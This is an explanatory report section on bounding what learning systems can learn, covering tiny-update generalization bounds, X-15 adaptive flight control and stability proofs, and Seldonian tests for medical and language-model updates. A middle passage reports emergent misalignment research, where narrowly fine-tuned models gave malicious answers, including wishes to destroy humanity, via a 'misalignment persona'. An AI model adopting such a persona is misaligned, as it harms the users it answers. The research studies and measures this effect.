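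The limit is far looser for a system that updates all its weights. To measure it, researchers trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence held exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and had no patterns to learn. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same rate applies to a model with 7.6 billion parameters, it could memorise about 3.4 gigabytes.

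Other methods give different rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. In each case, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. All these figures measure what particular training runs stored and are not proven upper limits. A better algorithm might store more, so a proof has to count all 16 bits of each parameter.

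Capacity also limits how misleading past performance can be. A learner may do well on the cases it has met and badly on new ones, because it has fitted accidents of its experience. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that a learner which retains little information can't do this by much. Suppose that it learns from n examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and let I be the mutual information between the examples and the learned state, which measures how much each reveals about the other. Then

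|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ²I/n)

The gap is the average loss on new cases from the same distribution minus the average loss on the examples. The number σ describes how widely the loss can vary, and is 1/2 for any loss between 0 and 1. The term I can never exceed the capacity of the learned state, which is 208 bits. In the formula, I must be in natural units. One bit is about 0.693 natural units, so 208 bits become about 144. With 7,500 problems, the limit on the gap is √(2 × 0.25 × 144 / 7,500) ≈ 0.098, or about 10 percentage points.

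An auditor can do this calculation before the system has learned anything, and the result holds for every algorithm that might choose the 13 numbers. It does not say how accurate the system will become, only that its expected accuracy on new problems will be within about 10 points of its expected accuracy on the problems it practised. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples. The same formula gives very different limits for other learned states:

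| Learned state | Capacity in bits | Possible states | Largest expected gap after 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit parameter | 16 | 65,536 | 2.7 points |
| Thirteen 16-bit parameters | 208 | 4 × 10^62 | 9.8 points |
| A context of 1,000 tokens | 16,600 | 10^5,000 | 88 points |
| All 7.6 billion parameters, at 16 bits each | 1.2 × 10^11 | about 10^(3.7 × 10^10) | no useful limit |

Xu and Raginsky's formula concerns an average over all the sets of examples that the system might have received, but the counting bound leads to a similar result for a single run. For one fixed system, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of its loss on n examples being more than t below its true average is at most e^(−2nt²). With 2^208 systems to choose from, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 2^208 times as large. Setting that product to 5 per cent, with n = 7,500, gives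 t = 0.099. So with 95 per cent confidence, none of the 4 × 10^62 systems has a true average loss more than 0.1 above its loss on the examples, and this holds whichever one the learning rule picks.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a refined version of this argument, in which an update that compresses into fewer bits gets a tighter bound. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B with a much larger update, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate the result and rounded each TinyLoRA parameter to one of five levels. The bound still holds because it depends only on the final update's size and measured performance, regardless of how they found the update. With between 440,000 and 2.5 million problems in each subject, they could guarantee an accuracy 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming,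 general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the original model, which proves that the training taught the model something that carries over to new problems.

Coarse rounding could also help with exhaustive testing. Thirteen parameters with five fixed levels each would allow 5^13 systems, or about 1.2 billion. At a minute per test, ten thousand machines could test them all in about twelve weeks. It is unclear how well such a crude update would learn, since Morris and colleagues got more accuracy per bit from 32-bit numbers than from 16-bit ones.

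All these bounds are better suited to ordinary errors than to rare and serious harm. Suppose the loss counts harmful answers and the updated system gives none on its 7,500 examples. A sharper form of the counting argument then limits harmful answers to at most 2 per cent of those it gives to similar requests, with 95 per cent confidence. A service that handles a million requests a day could stay within this limit and still give nearly 20,000 harmful answers daily. The bound also requires that the examples be independent and that future requests come from the same distribution. Neither is likely for an assistant whose users adapt to it. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantee fails when the subject changes, unless someone supplies labelled examples from the new subject. They leave environments that change between training and deployment to future work.

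### Narrow training with broad effects

The thirteen numbers affect every answer the model gives, including answers on subjects absent from its training. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, measured such side effects in a simulated robot arm. They used TinyLoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter control model to carry objects higher on two tasks, then tested it on eight others that the original model completed 96 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning with 8 parameters, the arm carried objects a few millimetres higher on the two trained tasks, but its success rate on the other eight fell to 64 per cent.

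Updates with more parameters generally offered a better compromise between the goal and the other tasks. Tcheng and Zhu scaled each update down until the success rate on the eight other tasks was back at 90 per cent. At that point, the gain in height from reinforcement learning was more than ten times as large with 256 parameters as with 8. With more parameters to adjust, training could apparently find a change more specific to the goal.

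Narrow training can have much worse side effects in language models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. Some of the resulting models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including misogynistic remarks and statements that they wished to destroy humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a particular problem for auditing a learning system, because someone who inspects the new experience sees only bad code.

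Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, asked whether the effect depends on the size of the update. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with LoRA at rank 32 and once by changing all the weights. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, collected 800 answers, and had another language model judge them. After LoRA, 3.4 per cent of the answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. The difference persisted when they repeated the training with different random seeds, and models trained on secure code stayed close to zero. The smaller update therefore generalised more broadly from the same data.

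In a further experiment they varied the rank of the LoRA update:

| Rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

Drake and Eberstadt explain this with a direction that was in the model before fine-tuning. The direction is the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and, following earlier work, they treat it as a "misalignment persona". A model that acts more like this malicious character is also somewhat more likely to write insecure code. A low-rank update has little room to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it is easier to fit the training data by strengthening the persona, which then affects the model's behavior everywhere. Full fine-tuning has enough room to build a separate mechanism, so it doesn't need to strengthen the persona.

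Several measurements are consistent with this account. LoRA moved the model's activations towards the persona, most strongly at rank 1, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. Pushing the activations towards the persona made the insecure code easier for the model to predict before fine-tuning, but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the persona direction during LoRA training, misaligned answers fell to 2.0 per cent of coherent prose, compared with 5.1 per cent when they removed a random direction.

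However, a large update does not always protect against broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt used harmful medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning led to about 22 per cent misaligned answers. They suggest that giving bad advice is much closer to the persona than writing insecure code is, so even an unrestricted update reaches it. On this view, how broadly the training generalises depends on both the capacity of the update and the distance between the training task and general misalignment. That distance is hard to measure, and their geometric measure distinguished only weakly between tasks. They also did not test low-rank training on the medical data.

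Their evidence also comes mainly from one family of models, in which the strong effect of low rank appeared at 32 billion parameters but not at 7 or 14 billion. The comparison of ranks used a single random seed. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign OpenAI's GPT-4o, and conjecture that code lies closer to the persona in that model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found the opposite trend, with misalignment rising as rank increased from 4 to 128, though it too used one seed for each setting. Full fine-tuning on dangerous datasets in the same paper produced misalignment rates of 17 to 37 per cent. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, obtained broad misalignment in several model families without changing the weights, by adding vectors derived from one narrow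 task to the activations.

Even a rank-1 update of a 32-billion-parameter model contains millions of numbers, so none of these experiments shows how far a 13-parameter update could spread misalignment. If the update had a single 16-bit parameter, an auditor could find out by asking all 65,536 possible models the same open-ended questions. Thirteen parameters allow too many models to test this way, so the auditor has to restrict the parameters' values as well as their number, for example to a region in which every model provably meets the specification.

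## Adaptive flight control: a stability proof and its assumptions

An aircraft's control surfaces have much more effect in dense air than in thin air, so a tail movement that barely turns the aircraft at high altitude can turn it violently lower down. Adaptive controllers compensate by measuring how the aircraft responds and adjusting their own settings during flight, which makes them learning rules. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) traces them back to the 1950s. Their learned state is often only a few numbers, so limiting its capacity would achieve little. Engineers have instead tried to prove that the rule will keep those numbers within a safe range whatever the flight conditions.

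The most important of these settings is the gain, which determines how strongly a controller reacts to an error. With a gain of 0.3, if an aircraft rolls 10 degrees per second too fast, the controller moves the tail surfaces 3 degrees to correct it. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low, while too high a gain makes each correction overshoot and leads to a larger one in the opposite direction.

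### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Only the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. The MH-96 used the pilot's stick movements to calculate how fast the aircraft should be rotating, compared this with the measured rate, and multiplied the difference by a gain to move the control surfaces. It raised the gain until the surfaces began to tremble, a sign that the system was close to instability, and then adjusted it to keep the trembling below a set level. Pitch, roll and yaw each had their own gain, so the controller was essentially learning three numbers.

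This method did not require accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and it tolerated surprising changes. The X-15 once flew with half an inch of experimental coating on one side of its tail and handled as before. NASA considered the X-15 with the MH-96 better than the two with fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere.

But the gain was often wrong. Electrical noise, turbulence or frequent pilot inputs could push it too low. At high altitude, where the control surfaces had almost no air to push against, it rose to its maximum. It then tended to stay too high during the descent, because slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the trembling that would have lowered it as the air thickened. The hydraulics could also move the tail surfaces at no more than 26 degrees per second, so when the controller commanded faster movement, its corrections came late and could feed an oscillation.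 The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and on two flights the pitch corrections used up all the available movement, which briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft to 266,000 feet. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), the trouble began one minute after launch, when the motor of an experiment started arcing and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, Adams lost the pitch and roll dampers, and the aircraft slowly drifted to the right, while ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft then went into a spin and came out after three turns, but in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as the hydraulics allowed, and after another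 17 seconds the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. As of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing, not the controller, set off the accident, and they blame management for not requiring environmental tests of experimental equipment. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. But they conclude that the aircraft was destroyed by loads from the MH-96's oscillation, which Adams could probably have prevented by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control. The original accident board suspected that Adams was susceptible to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues call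 this speculation and find no evidence that disorientation affected the climb or the experiments. They point instead to a heavy workload and to a two-mode display, which Adams seems to have read as if it were in the other mode.

The MH-96 had a fixed minimum and maximum gain, so an auditor could have guaranteed that all three gains would stay within those limits whatever the pilot did. That guarantee would have been of little use during the descent, because a gain suited to the edge of space was far too high for denser air.

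### A proof for every starting point

General stability proofs for adaptive controllers arrived mainly at the end of the 1970s. The simplest case has a single error x, such as an unwanted rate of roll, which the controller should bring to zero. Without control, x changes at the rate ax, where a is a constant that the engineer does not know. If a is positive, any error grows exponentially. The controller applies a correction u = −kx, where k is the gain, so with x' for the rate of change of x,

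x' = ax + u = (a − k)x

The error dies away if k is greater than a. Since nobody knows a, the controller has to find a suitable k by itself, and it uses the learning rule

k' = γx²

where γ is a positive constant that sets the speed of learning. The gain rises as long as there is any error and stops rising when the error is gone.

To prove that this works, we need a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It resembles stored energy, in that a system whose Lyapunov function never increases cannot run away. Let k* = a + 1 and

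V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

The rate of change of V is then

V' = xx' + (k − k*)k'/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x²

V therefore never exceeds its starting value V₀. Since neither of its two terms can be negative, x stays within √(2V₀) of zero and k stays within √(2γV₀) of k*. The error must also approach zero over time, because V falls at the rate x² and can fall by at most V₀ in total. These results hold for every starting point and every value of a. The controller does not use k*, which appears only in the proof.

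Suppose a = 1, γ = 1, and the system starts with x = 1 and k = 0. Then V₀ = 2.5, and the proof guarantees that x stays below 2.24 and k below 4.24. In fact, x peaks at 1.41 and k settles at 2.41. The guaranteed limits depend on a, so an auditor who knows nothing about a can still use the proof to show that k will stay bounded, but can't calculate the limit.

### What a small constant push does

Now suppose that something pushes steadily on the aircraft, as a slightly distorted tail panel might. The equation for the error gains a constant d:

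x' = (a − k)x + d

V' becomes −x² + xd, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d, so V can now grow. The gain must grow without limit, because it can never fall and could level off only if x approached zero. The push prevents this by moving x away from zero whenever it gets close.

Once k is large, x stays close to d/(k − a), where the correction balances the push. The learning rule then gives k' ≈ γd²/(k − a)², and the solution is

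k ≈ a + (3γd²t)^(1/3)

With a = γ = 1, d = 0.1 and time in seconds, k is about 4 after 17 minutes, 32 after 12 days and 312 after 32 years. Meanwhile x keeps shrinking, to about 0.003 after 12 days, so an engineer who monitors only the error would think the controller was steadily improving.

A high gain does no harm in these equations, but they leave out parts of a real aircraft, such as hydraulics that take time to move. Suppose the correction has to pass through two stages in a row that each lag by a tenth of a second. At one frequency, the effect of each correction then arrives half a cycle late, after the error has changed sign, and adds to the error. If the gain is small, this addition is too weak to keep an oscillation going. For a = 1, a standard stability test gives k = 16.2 as the limit above which oscillations grow. The drifting gain passes this limit after about 32 hours, when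 x is still below 0.01. The growing oscillation then raises the gain even faster, and the rule cannot lower the gain again.

### The Rohrs counterexample

The published algorithms of the time were more elaborate but had the same weakness, as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982). Other researchers found errors in the paper's simulations, and Rohrs and colleagues corrected them in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). The journal version (1985) appeared with an editor's note on how much discussion the work had caused.

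The existing proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the complexity of the plant, which is the engineers' word for the system under control. They also assumed a known relative degree, which determines how directly the output responds to the input. Rohrs and colleagues objected that every physical system has additional fast dynamics that its model omits, and that no system is free of outside disturbances. In their example, the controller treats the plant as the simple system 2/(s + 1), where s is the usual symbol for taking a rate of change. The real plant is

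y = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229) × u

The second factor is a well-damped response that dies out about 15 times as fast as the first, so a designer might reasonably leave it out. The controller calculates u from the command r and the output y, using one adjustable gain for each. The gain on y starts at −0.65. If it stayed constant, the system would be stable at any value from there to about −17. Rohrs and colleagues ran the learning rule with different commands and disturbances:

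| Command r | Disturbance to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle while the gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | output settles for a long time with a lasting error, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the response arrives half a cycle late. A wave at this frequency caused instability even though the gains were still well within the stable range. A designer can keep such waves out of the commands but cannot control disturbances, and in the last two runs the disturbance did not have to be at a special frequency. Rohrs and colleagues stress that any disturbance, however small, will make the gain drift to instability if it persists long enough. The time this takes is inversely proportional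 to the square of the disturbance's size, as in the simple example above. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence.

The stability proofs contained no mistake, and an auditor who checked every line of them and of the controller's code would have found nothing wrong. The error was in assumptions about the aircraft and its surroundings, which are not part of the learning rule. Because a flight controller's specification concerns an aircraft, the proof has to include a description of the aircraft, and that description may be wrong. The running average with a cutoff at 8 avoids this problem because its specification concerns only the stored number.

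### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to clamp the gain between fixed limits, which engineers call projection. Take the simple controller with its two lags, and suppose the engineer knows that a lies between 0 and 3. Every gain between 3 and 9.8 is then stable for every possible a, so capping the gain at 8 stops the drift before the controller becomes unstable. But adaptive control was supposed to make such knowledge of a unnecessary, and an engineer who has it could fix the gain at 8 and do without learning. Learning is worthwhile when there are many unknown numbers and no single setting performs well across all their possible values, but the safe region is then much harder to find. For a neural network, someone would have to certify a whole region of its weights.

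Proving that a clamped controller tolerates unmodeled dynamics also took a long time. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* says that establishing practically meaningful stability margins was still an open problem after the foundational work of the early 1980s. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues give a proof for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure, using a smooth form of clamping.

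Another repair is a dead zone, in which the controller stops learning whenever the error is small. If it ignores errors below 0.05, the push of 0.1 in the earlier example can raise the gain only to 3, because the error then falls to 0.05 and learning stops. The controller will never correct errors smaller than 0.05. The designer also has to know how strong disturbances can get, because a push of 1 would keep the error above 0.05 until the gain reached 21, past the limit of 16.2.

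Leakage uses the rule k' = γx² − σk, which constantly pulls the gain back towards zero. For σ = 0.01 and the same push of 0.1, the gain settles at about 1.75. Holding it at 16.2 would take a constant push of about 6, so the designer can know the disturbances much less precisely than with a dead zone. However, the controller gradually loses what it has learned. Even without any push, the gain sinks until it equals a, and the error settles at 0.1 instead of falling to zero.

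The remaining repair restricts the controller's experience instead of changing the learning rule. If the commands contain enough different frequencies, only the right parameters will reproduce the desired response to all of them, and small disturbances then cause only small errors in the parameters. Long stretches of steady flight don't provide this variety. An engineer can add test movements, but these disturb the flight, and a wave at the wrong frequency can destabilise the system, as the first run in the table shows.

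In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested how a modern controller would have handled Adams's flight. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had, but did not recover from the spin as the real one did. With a controller whose stability proof accounts for the limits of the control surfaces, the simulated aircraft completed the same flight safely.

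Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but the simulation does not support so broad a claim. Their proof allows for control surfaces that lose effectiveness or reach their limits, and the simulation tested only a fault of this kind. According to Barshi and colleagues, the arcing also led to erroneous data and a malfunctioning flight computer, and the proof does not cover a controller that learns from false measurements.

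### Neural networks in flight and the regulators

NASA kept working on adaptive control after the accident. An adaptive controller planned for its Space Launch System rocket uses ideas from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that changed its weights in flight to compensate for simulated damage.

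Lyapunov proofs can cover some networks of this type. Lavretsky's lecture course *Adaptive Control* (2024) includes networks built from radial basis functions, which are fixed bump-shaped functions φ_i that each respond to one part of the range of x. Only the weights w_i that multiply them change. Suppose that the error follows x' = f(x) + u, where f is unknown, and let the controller use

u = −x − Σ w_iφ_i(x), with the learning rule w_i' = γxφ_i(x)

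Let w_i* be the weights that fit f best, and ε(x) the difference that remains between f and this best fit. With V = x²/2 + Σ (w_i − w_i*)²/(2γ), the same steps as before lead to

V' = −x² + xε(x)

This is the equation for the constant push, with ε(x) in place of d. A network with finitely many units rarely fits an unknown function exactly, so its approximation error can make the weights drift even in calm air. The designer therefore needs a clamp, a dead zone or leakage here too, along with a limit on ε. That limit normally holds only for the range of x that the bumps cover, so the proof must also show that x never leaves that range.

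Johann Schumann and Pramod Gupta at NASA's Ames Research Center took a different approach to certification, using a monitor that estimates during flight how far to trust the network's current output. The monitor can warn a pilot or trigger a switch to a conventional controller. But it detects trouble only as it develops, which may leave little time to respond. On the X-15, only 24 seconds passed between the end of the spin and the break-up.

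Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on systems that finish learning before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, covering models frozen at approval and excluding those that learn in operation. EASA's 2024 concept paper, the second version of this guidance, is built around "learning assurance", which means evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the resulting model copes with new data. It is hard to see how a developer could supply this evidence for learning that has not happened yet. The paper also asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, which limits the experience it is permitted to have.

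Aviation ranks software by the harm its failure could cause. Level A, the highest, is for catastrophic failures and normally includes software that can make an aircraft uncontrollable. EASA's 2024 paper states that the agency will at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B, even if the model is frozen, and will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D.

EASA began to turn its guidance into rules in November 2025. Its first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and a second, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the framework to each branch of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). A draft third version of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, which may operate without a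 human present (EASA announcement, 2026). EASA does not list learning in service among these additions. Reinforcement learning need not continue in service, since a controller can train in a simulator and then fly with its weights frozen. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

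## Testing each update before use: Seldonian algorithms and medical devices

A flight controller adjusts its gains many times a second, so nobody can test each new setting before the aircraft flies with it. A hospital's diagnostic software, by contrast, might collect cases for a month, learn from them offline and propose an update, which leaves time for testing before doctors rely on it. An auditor who examines such a system before release has to verify that no update can skip the test and work out how often the test will let a bad update through, but doesn't have to predict what the system will learn.

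*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general framework. The paper calls an algorithm Seldonian if it keeps the probability of a bad result below a level the user chooses. The name comes from Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

### How the test works

Most learning algorithms maximise a single score. A user who wants to prevent some behaviour can subtract a penalty for it from the score, but has to guess how large the penalty should be, and the algorithm may still accept the behaviour in exchange for better performance elsewhere. A Seldonian algorithm treats the behaviour as a separate constraint:

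1. The user defines a function g so that g(s) is above zero whenever the learned state s behaves unacceptably. To limit failures to 5 per cent, for example, g(s) is the failure rate of s minus 0.05. The user also chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of ending up with an unacceptable state.
2. The algorithm splits its data into two parts. In the regression experiments of Thomas and colleagues, 20 per cent of the data went to learning and 80 per cent to the test.
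3. Using only the first part, the algorithm chooses one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass.
4. Using only the second part, the held-out data, it calculates an upper bound on g for this candidate. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the system normally stays as it was.

The user never needs to know g(s) for any particular state, because the algorithm estimates it from the data. If D is the data and a(D) is whatever the algorithm a returns, the guarantee is

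Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable by definition. The probability refers to the data, since the held-out cases might by bad luck be unusually favourable. If a thousand hospitals drew separate data from the same population and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about 50 of them to receive a model that breaks the limit. This doesn't mean that a model that has passed is acceptable with 95 per cent probability. If a learner proposed only bad updates, the test would stop at least 95 per cent of them, and every update that passed would be bad.

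The calculation in step 4 is the same whether the candidate is a straight line through some points or a neural network that nobody understands. An auditor can therefore verify the test, and the procedure that keeps the held-out data separate, without being able to follow the learning. The held-out data must stay separate from the learning. Suppose a learner has 100 candidates that all break the limit, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking acceptable on the held-out cases. On average, five of them will look acceptable, and a learner with access to the test results will pick one of those.

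### Student grades and insulin doses

Thomas and colleagues tried the framework on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, using nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade in the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the gap between the two average errors was 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The researchers then required a gap of at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05. Three versions of their algorithm produced gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

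These versions calculated the bound with Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the held-out measurements follows a normal distribution. This is nearly true for large samples, so the guarantee is only approximate, and Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms quasi-Seldonian. A strict guarantee can require far more data. In an artificial hiring example, the t-test version needed data on about 10,000 past applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while a strict version needed about 300,000.

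Their other main experiment concerned type 1 diabetes. People with this condition inject insulin before meals, and a simple calculator recommends the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

The right values of CF and CR differ from person to person. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. In the experiment, a doctor gave a simulated patient a range of plausible values for both numbers, and the calculator used a random pair from this range each day. The algorithm could then switch to one of 27 narrower ranges, but only if this would not make low blood sugar more common. It evaluated each narrower range before anyone used it, using data from the days when the random pair had fallen inside that range. Because there were only 27 candidates, all fixed in advance, the researchers tested every candidate on all the data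 instead of splitting it. They made each test stricter by dividing δ = 0.05 by 28, to allow for the 27 candidates and the original range.

Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never chose a range that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement after a month of data, and always did after roughly 180 days. A conventional algorithm, whose score included a penalty for low blood sugar, often made low blood sugar more common when it had little data. The Seldonian algorithm often increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, which its constraint did not prohibit. When the researchers prohibited that increase instead, every candidate either broke the rule or lowered the score, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial.

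In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They first trained a separate network, the cost model, to predict which of two answers people would consider more harmful. An updated language model passes if the upper bound on the average cost of its answers to held-out prompts is low enough. The guarantee therefore applies to the cost model's scores. If the cost model rates a dangerous answer as harmless, the test will not detect it. Even if the scores are accurate, one terrible answer among a thousand good ones may barely change the average.

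### A worked example

Hoeffding's inequality, which also limited the error of the 13-parameter updates, gives a strict bound without assuming a normal distribution. For m independent cases, each counted as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, we set the probability e^(−2mt²) equal to δ and solve for the gap t. The result is a bound that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ:

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

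Suppose an update to diagnostic software fails on 2 per cent of the held-out cases, the limit is 5 per cent and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 cases, the square-root term is 0.039, so the upper bound is about 5.9 per cent and the test rejects the update. With 2,000 cases, the bound is about 4.7 per cent and the update passes with the same observed failure rate. At that rate, it needs at least 1,665 cases to pass.

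Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary here, because it allows for every possible distribution between 0 and 1. When each case is simply a success or a failure, an exact binomial calculation is just as rigorous and puts the upper bound for 20 failures in 1,000 cases at about 2.9 per cent. By that method, even an update with 4 failures in 200 cases would pass. A better formula helps little with very rare failures, though. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful, a developer needs about three million held-out cases with no harmful answers.

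### What repetition costs

A system that keeps learning has to be tested repeatedly. By the union bound, the chance that at least one bad update passes is no more than the sum of the chances for each test. For twenty updates at δ = 0.05, that sum is 1, which guarantees nothing. If each test uses fresh, independent data, the limit falls to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This worst case assumes that the learner proposes a bad update every time, but a guarantee has to allow for it.

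The developer can instead divide the 5 per cent among the twenty updates, which leaves δ = 0.0025 for each. The software with 2 per cent observed failures then needs 3,329 held-out cases per update, about twice as many as before. If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the developer can allow the k-th update a probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These amounts shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds 0.05, however long the system runs. The number of cases needed grows slowly:

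| Update | δ for this update | Held-out cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 2,050 |
| 20th | 0.00012 | 5,020 |
| 1,752nd | 0.000000016 | 9,963 |

A system updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer sometimes is, would reach its 1,752nd update after a year. Testing all of those updates would require about 15.5 million new cases, and someone or something would have to judge whether each was a failure. The exact binomial calculation would reduce this number a good deal, but the developer would still need new cases for every update.

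Reusing the same held-out cases saves data, and it is safe if the developer fixes all the candidates in advance and divides δ among them, as in the insulin experiment. It is riskier if earlier test results influence later candidates, because those candidates are then chosen partly using the same data that will test them. Thomas and colleagues list the reuse of data over many runs as an open question. They suggest confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously for every size of a growing data set.

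Errors also add up across users. If a million insulin pumps each learn from their own patient and test each update at δ = 0.05, every patient has the promised protection, but one round of updates could still leave up to 50,000 patients, on average, with worse settings.

### When the held-out data are unlike the patients

All these calculations assume that the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Suppose that 90 per cent of the scans in the example come from adults, for whom the update fails 1 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent come from children, for whom it fails 11 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 2 per cent. If a children's clinic opens and half the scans come from children, the rate rises to 6 per cent, even though the software has not changed since it passed.

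*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to such changes. The user states the future proportions of the groups, or a range for each, and the algorithm gives more weight to cases from groups that will become more common. If children may make up as much as 30 per cent of patients, each child's scan counts three times and each adult's slightly less than once. The estimated failure rate is then 4 per cent. The test needs more data because a few heavily weighted cases now strongly influence the result. With the t-test that Giguere and colleagues use, about 2,800 cases would bring the upper bound in this example down to 5 per cent, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require about 135,000. In their experiments on census records and the Brazilian student data, models from earlier methods sometimes broke the fairness limits after the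 population changed, but models from the new method did not.

The method assumes that only the sizes of the groups change. If children start arriving with a different disease, or the hospital buys a new scanner, reweighting the old cases doesn't help, because they no longer represent the new ones. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies another kind of change, in which a condition becomes more or less common within a group but still looks the same in the data. Suppose the software flags 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones in each of two groups, and 20 per cent of each group is ill. It then flags 24 per cent of both groups. If illness in one group rises to 40 per cent, the software will flag 38 per cent of that group, so a guarantee of equal flagging rates fails. A guarantee of equal error rates among the ill and among the healthy still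 holds, whatever the size of the shift.

Other work aims at guarantees that hold across a range of future conditions. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) limit how fast a model's predictions can change as the mix of groups changes, which yields fairness guarantees for every mix within a range. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), researchers in 2020 extended Seldonian algorithms to environments that change over time. Small shifts that each seem harmless when they happen can add up over a long history.

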